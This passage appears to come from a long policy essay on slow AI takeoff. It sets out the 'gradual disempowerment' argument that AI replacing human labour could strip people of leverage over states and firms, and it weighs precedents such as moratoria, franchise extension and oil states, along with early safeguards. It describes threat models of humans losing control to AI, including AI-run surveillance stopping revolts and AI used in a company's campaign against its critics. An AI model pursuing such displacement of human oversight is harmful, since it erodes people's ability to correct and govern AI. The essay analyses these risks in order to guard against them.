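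These scores would change during a slow takeoff. Better algorithms would let more people train dangerous models on fewer chips, which would lower the first and fourth scores. A serious accident could raise the score for shared fear, as the ozone hole did. An effective ban would therefore be technically easiest in the early years, but might not be politically easiest until later.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the most sobering precedent for a decades-long ban on superintelligence, because it tried to suppress a military technology that states could develop in secret. The test ban is a more encouraging precedent for monitoring, but it lasted partly because it let the arms race continue. The bans on cloning and gene-edited babies show that a norm can survive for a long time without a world treaty, though far less money and power were at stake.

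A short moratorium has better precedents in the gene-splicing and virus pauses. But even a short one would sacrifice more in AI, where effective compute now grows about tenfold a year. Developers would forgo roughly fourfold growth in a pause as long as the gene-splicing one (seven months) and about 1,500-fold growth in one as long as the virus pause (38 months).

The gene-splicing pause also had a natural end, since the scientists had already called for a conference to decide what came next. Treaties offer less guidance on when to end a ban. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares major arms-control and environmental agreements and finds that none specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most only set out how a single state can leave. A moratorium meant to last until AI is safe would need a test for when that point had come, and its drafters would have almost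 no precedent to work from.

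## How slow change could weaken the power to respond

Extra time helps people only while they can still make governments and companies respond to them. Workers can strike, taxpayers can withhold money and soldiers can refuse orders, and these threats work because governments and companies need their cooperation. A slow takeoff could remove that need over several decades, leaving people with little power to change anything even if they had plenty of time to object.

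### Gradual disempowerment

The fullest case for this worry comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument needs no rebellion by AI systems and no sudden jump in ability:

1. States and markets serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because states and markets need human work.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in one role after another.
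3. Firms and governments that keep people in those roles lose ground to rivals that don't, so most of them switch.
4. Once they no longer need people, they lose less by ignoring what people want.
5. Institutions drift towards whatever brings in money or keeps their leaders in power, and AI helps them pursue it more effectively.
6. People eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps for good.

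In the United States, household spending makes up about 70 per cent of output and workers receive about 60 per cent of output, so firms mostly sell to people who earn their money by working. Governments also depend on people. A government that taxes wages gains when its citizens are healthy and educated, and even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

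Most of the replacements would look sensible at the time. A tax office that checks returns with AI catches more fraud, and a border force that uses drones loses fewer guards. Suppose institutions replace 5 per cent of their remaining human roles each year. After 14 years people fill just under half of the original roles, and after 30 years about a fifth. If a general strike can stop the country only while people fill at least half of the roles, workers lose that power in year 14, even though that year's cuts are no larger than earlier ones. These numbers are invented to illustrate how gradual replacement could end people's leverage quite suddenly.

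Voters might get no warning from their wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise as AI automates the first tasks, then collapse before it has automated all of them. Voters could therefore be most content shortly before they lose their bargaining power.

People could also grow richer while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, and they know of no concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

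### How losses in one area spread

Companies can use their economic power to influence the state, which voters might hope to use to protect their own place in the economy. A company that has replaced its staff with AI has more money for lobbying and for campaigns that make the replacement seem normal. Tobacco companies used similar methods to influence both law and public attitudes for decades.

Culture could change in a similar way. Ideologies have depended on people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading an ideology no matter what happened to its followers. If AI also became people's main source of news and company, it would partly shape their opinions about AI.

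Expectations of automation could speed up the process. Students have less reason to train for a job that may soon vanish, and employers have less reason to teach them. The resulting shortage of skilled people gives employers another reason to automate.

Some remedies would only shift the problem to the state. If a government taxes AI profits and supports everyone from the proceeds, people come to depend on the state instead of employers, just as the state stops depending on them. A government that protects its citizens from harmful AI content also gains more control over what they read.

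Each of these links is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues argue mostly from incentives and offer little data on how strong the links are. The history of voting rights and the record of oil-rich states provide better evidence of how governments treat people they don't need.

### Reform as a concession

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites gave other people the vote, although it led to higher taxes on the rich, because they feared revolution. A ruling class can promise payments to calm an angry population, but the population knows that the payments can stop once the anger has passed. Extending the vote makes the promise credible because the new voters can set taxes themselves.

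A simplified version of their model shows how much the vote is worth. Suppose the rich pay T in any year when revolution is a serious threat, and nothing in other years. The threat exists now and returns in each later year with probability q. As in the benefit-sharing model, δ is the weight people give to the next period. The promise of payments is then worth

T × [1 − δ(1 − q)] / (1 − δ).

The vote secures T every year, so it is worth T / (1 − δ). If δ is 0.9 and the threat returns in one year out of ten, the promise is worth 19 per cent as much as the vote, and people have reason to hold out for the vote. If the threat returns in eight years out of ten, the promise is worth 82 per cent as much, and people may accept payments instead. This is how Acemoglu and Robinson explain why Germany, whose socialist party was by far the largest in Europe, built a welfare state without becoming a real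 democracy.

AI could weaken the threat of revolution. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with advanced surveillance could predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on the government. If revolution became permanently hopeless, the rich in this model would have no reason to offer payments or votes.

People who already have the vote are in a stronger position, but the model assumes that nobody can take it away. Acemoglu and Robinson drop that assumption in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, where a rich elite loses more from democracy when a society is very unequal, and so has more reason to mount a coup. If AI concentrated wealth, it could therefore endanger existing democracies as well as make new ones less likely.

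There is good evidence that fear of revolution contributed to reform in Britain. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1831 reform bill, said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Aidt and Franck's *Democratization under the threat of revolution* finds that political violence affected the 1831 election, which was essential to the 1832 reform. Aidt, Leon and colleagues' *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that credible threats also led to reform elsewhere in Europe and in Africa. British taxes then rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, although the First World War accounts for part of the increase.

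*What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, a study of a House of Commons vote in March 1831, finds that peaceful agitation, mass support and political expedience mattered as well as fear. *Democracy by Mistake* (Treisman, 2020) finds that deliberate choice by rulers can explain at most about a third of all democratisations since 1800. In most of the others, rulers who wanted to keep power made mistakes, such as calling an election that they then lost. This finding weakens the theory that rulers grant reform as a concession, but it isn't reassuring about AI, because a ruler with good AI advisers might make fewer mistakes.

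### Governments that live on oil

A government that took most of its revenue from a few AI companies would resemble one funded mainly by oil, which political scientists call a rentier state. Such governments gain less from building schools because they can fund themselves without an educated workforce. Their citizens also have less bargaining power, since they pay little tax.

Rich democracies are still far from this position. Taxes on corporate profits supplied about 12 per cent of tax revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil has supplied about three-quarters of the Saudi government's revenue. If AI companies' share of a government's revenue rose towards the Saudi figure, that would be a warning sign.

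Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined records going back to 1800 and concluded in 2011 that it does not. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that this was true only until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to keep far more of the profits. In 2019 Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most of the countries they studied became less democratic after large oil discoveries, but not those that already had fairly strong democracies.

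Oil-rich dictatorships also differ widely in how they treat their people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute much of the difference between generous and neglectful oil states to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan took power during a left-wing rebellion and had an urgent reason to win people over. His generosity fits the theory of reform as a concession, so it gives little reason to expect similar treatment for people who could no longer threaten a revolt.

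Norway is the best-known exception. It had a stable democracy, capable officials and an active press before it found oil, and its people have done very well from the money. This is encouraging for countries that build strong institutions before AI becomes their main source of wealth. But oil supplies only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, and the government still needs people to staff its hospitals and army, so Norway's success may not carry over to a state that no longer needs its citizens' work.

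Oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers who depend on it some reason to develop the rest of the economy. Rulers who depend on AI would lack that reason, because AI does not run out. But an AI company has to keep spending on better models or lose its customers to a rival, so it may have less spare profit than an oil company for a government to collect.

### Dependence on AI

Even a government that wanted to restrain AI could wait so long that the political backlash would be too great. Barnett points out that investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. A halt would hurt those investors, and probably many people with pensions invested in shares. As hospitals, armies and households came to rely on AI, more people would stand to lose from a halt.

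Suppose that switching off advanced AI for a year costs 1 per cent of output while firms use it for a few tasks, and 20 per cent once they use it for most tasks. Governments have survived many 1 per cent recessions. A 20 per cent loss would exceed what the United States lost in any single year of the Great Depression. Barnett's proposed ban would cost much less, since it leaves existing models in use. But if one of those models turned out to be dangerous, shutting it down would cost closer to 20 per cent.

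The companies would resist as well. Barnett expects their leaders to believe in advanced AI and have much to gain from it, and their own systems could help them win over the public. He cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that tried to discredit its critics. Each year without a catastrophe would also help the companies by making the people who warned of one look more alarmist.

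In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik adds that even in a soft takeoff, AI would eventually think too fast for people to keep up, as already happens in some share trading. People would then have to hand power to AI systems they trusted or to fast digital copies of human minds. He also notes that a ruler who can reprogram their servants need not fear rebellion. If he is right, a slow takeoff gives people longer to decide whom or what to trust, but they still have to decide before they fall behind.

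### Protecting a minimum income

A minimum income would keep people fed while they lost influence, but it would not by itself let them stop a later government from cutting it. A government could cut it gradually by leaving the payment unchanged while prices rose. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, a fixed payment of $12,000 would be worth about $6,600 at the original prices after 20 years.

A constitutional guarantee of a minimum income would make it harder to cut the payment openly, since most constitutions require more than a simple majority to amend. It should include a formula for raising the payment with prices, or inflation could reduce its value without an amendment. But a guarantee works only if courts enforce it and officials obey the courts. If the government had replaced most of those officials with AI systems under its control, a court order might have very little effect.

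A government could not quietly seize shares or other assets held in people's own names, but people would have to receive them early. Trammell and Ho warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that people with little savings during the transition could be unable to support themselves afterwards. Owning assets may also not be enough to preserve influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that England's landed aristocrats had enormous wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs whose wealth grew faster.

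Votes are the most valuable protection, because they let people remove a government that cuts their income or takes their shares. Most people lack this protection. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, estimates that only about one person in eight lives in a liberal democracy. Where people can vote, owned assets and a constitutional guarantee would still be worth adding, because a government would then have to take several unpopular steps in public before it could cut off the income.

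### Power without work

Pensioners show that people can have political influence without working. In Britain the state pension has since 2011 normally risen each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5 per cent, and governments have been very reluctant to change this. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and most workers expect to become pensioners. The British government froze most benefits for working-age people from 2016 to 2020, while pensions kept rising. Many people receiving those benefits had no job either, so work alone does not explain who has influence.

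The comparison with pensioners is encouraging up to a point. Pensioners are a minority in a country that still depends on other people's work, and voters think pensioners have earned their pensions. A jobless majority would have even more votes, but its government would depend far less on its citizens than any British government has, and nobody knows how much power elections would give people in those conditions.

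Another reply is that laws and elections can outlast the conditions that produced them. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing social values probably helped women win the vote, so moral beliefs can expand rights even when fear is not the main cause. Officials also follow rules out of habit and professional pride. Kulveit and colleagues do not expect elections to disappear, but they worry that politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones, until voters were choosing between people who decided very little.

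AI could also help citizens. A tenants' group could use it to read a thousand-page bill overnight, find the clause that affects rents and write to every member of the legislature. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests and work fast enough to keep up with other AI systems. This would help most if citizens had systems about as good as those of governments and large companies, which would have far more money to spend on AI.

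### Backlash

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the feedback loops in scenarios like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe all make matters worse. He thinks these scenarios leave out the most important human response, negative feedback, in which people notice a change, dislike it, organise against it and so slow or redirect it.

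Fear of superintelligence could cause a political upheaval long before superintelligence exists, just as a sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička calls this upheaval a "social singularity", a response strong enough to change how AI develops or even prevent superintelligence. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. Many of the people losing work now are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to demand limits on AI.

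He also doubts the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and in China the Communist Party controls companies and public debate. Some countries might therefore slow the replacement of people even if others did not.

The votes against data centres in November 2026 support Jedlička's view, since they show people organising against AI's expansion while most of them still have jobs. But many of those voters were worried about electricity bills, and a backlash can also fail. Jedlička acknowledges that a government could suppress a revolt and come out stronger, that a very capable AI might see unrest coming, and that decline could continue for a long time before people suddenly rebelled. He does not work out which conditions would lead to each outcome.

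He therefore disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues largely about timing. They expect AI-equipped police to be able to stop a revolt eventually, while he expects people to revolt before the police can do so. The Luddites lost to the army even though they rebelled early in industrialisation, and people who rebelled late in an AI takeoff could face an army that no longer needed soldiers.

### Which measures must come early

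Suppose the public's political strength starts at 100 and falls by 5 per cent a year, while opposition to a measure starts at 30 and grows by 8 per cent a year. The public remains the stronger side, and can force the measure through, for a little over nine years. If politicians need five years to pass a law after the first signs of a problem, they have to start by year four. If most voters become alarmed only in year ten, they are too late, even in a takeoff that lasts 30 years.

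The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a measure should come early if AI's spread weakens its supporters or strengthens its opponents.

| Measure | Why it gets harder | When to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular figures on AI's share of output, tax revenue and official decisions | Later figures mean little without a starting point | Now |
| Registers of AI chips and ways to monitor them | Chips spread, and more firms come to depend on them | Now |
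| Limits on political spending by AI companies | Richer companies can spend more to defeat the limits | Before their profits grow much larger |
| Human command of police and armies, with a right to refuse unlawful orders | Automated forces have nobody left to refuse | Before governments automate either |
| Wide ownership of AI shares | The shares become dearer and their owners more powerful | While the public can still afford or demand a stake |
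| A small guaranteed income with legal protection | Recipients lose bargaining power as work disappears | While wages still fund most of the budget |

Governments can leave until later the size of the payment, tax rates, retraining and rules for particular industries, because these depend on how AI develops and a legislature can adjust them as it learns more. An early law on a guaranteed income therefore needs to settle only who qualifies and how the payment rises.

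Early action is also risky because governments would make the rules that are hardest to change when they knew least about AI. Most of the measures in the table would do little harm if AI progress stalled, which is a good reason to prefer them. The rule on police and armies is the most difficult. Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits on AI tend to disadvantage the countries that adopt them, and that countries that give AI more power may overtake the rest. A government that expected a rival to automate its army would be very reluctant to keep people in command of its own, so this rule probably needs an international agreement as well as a national law.
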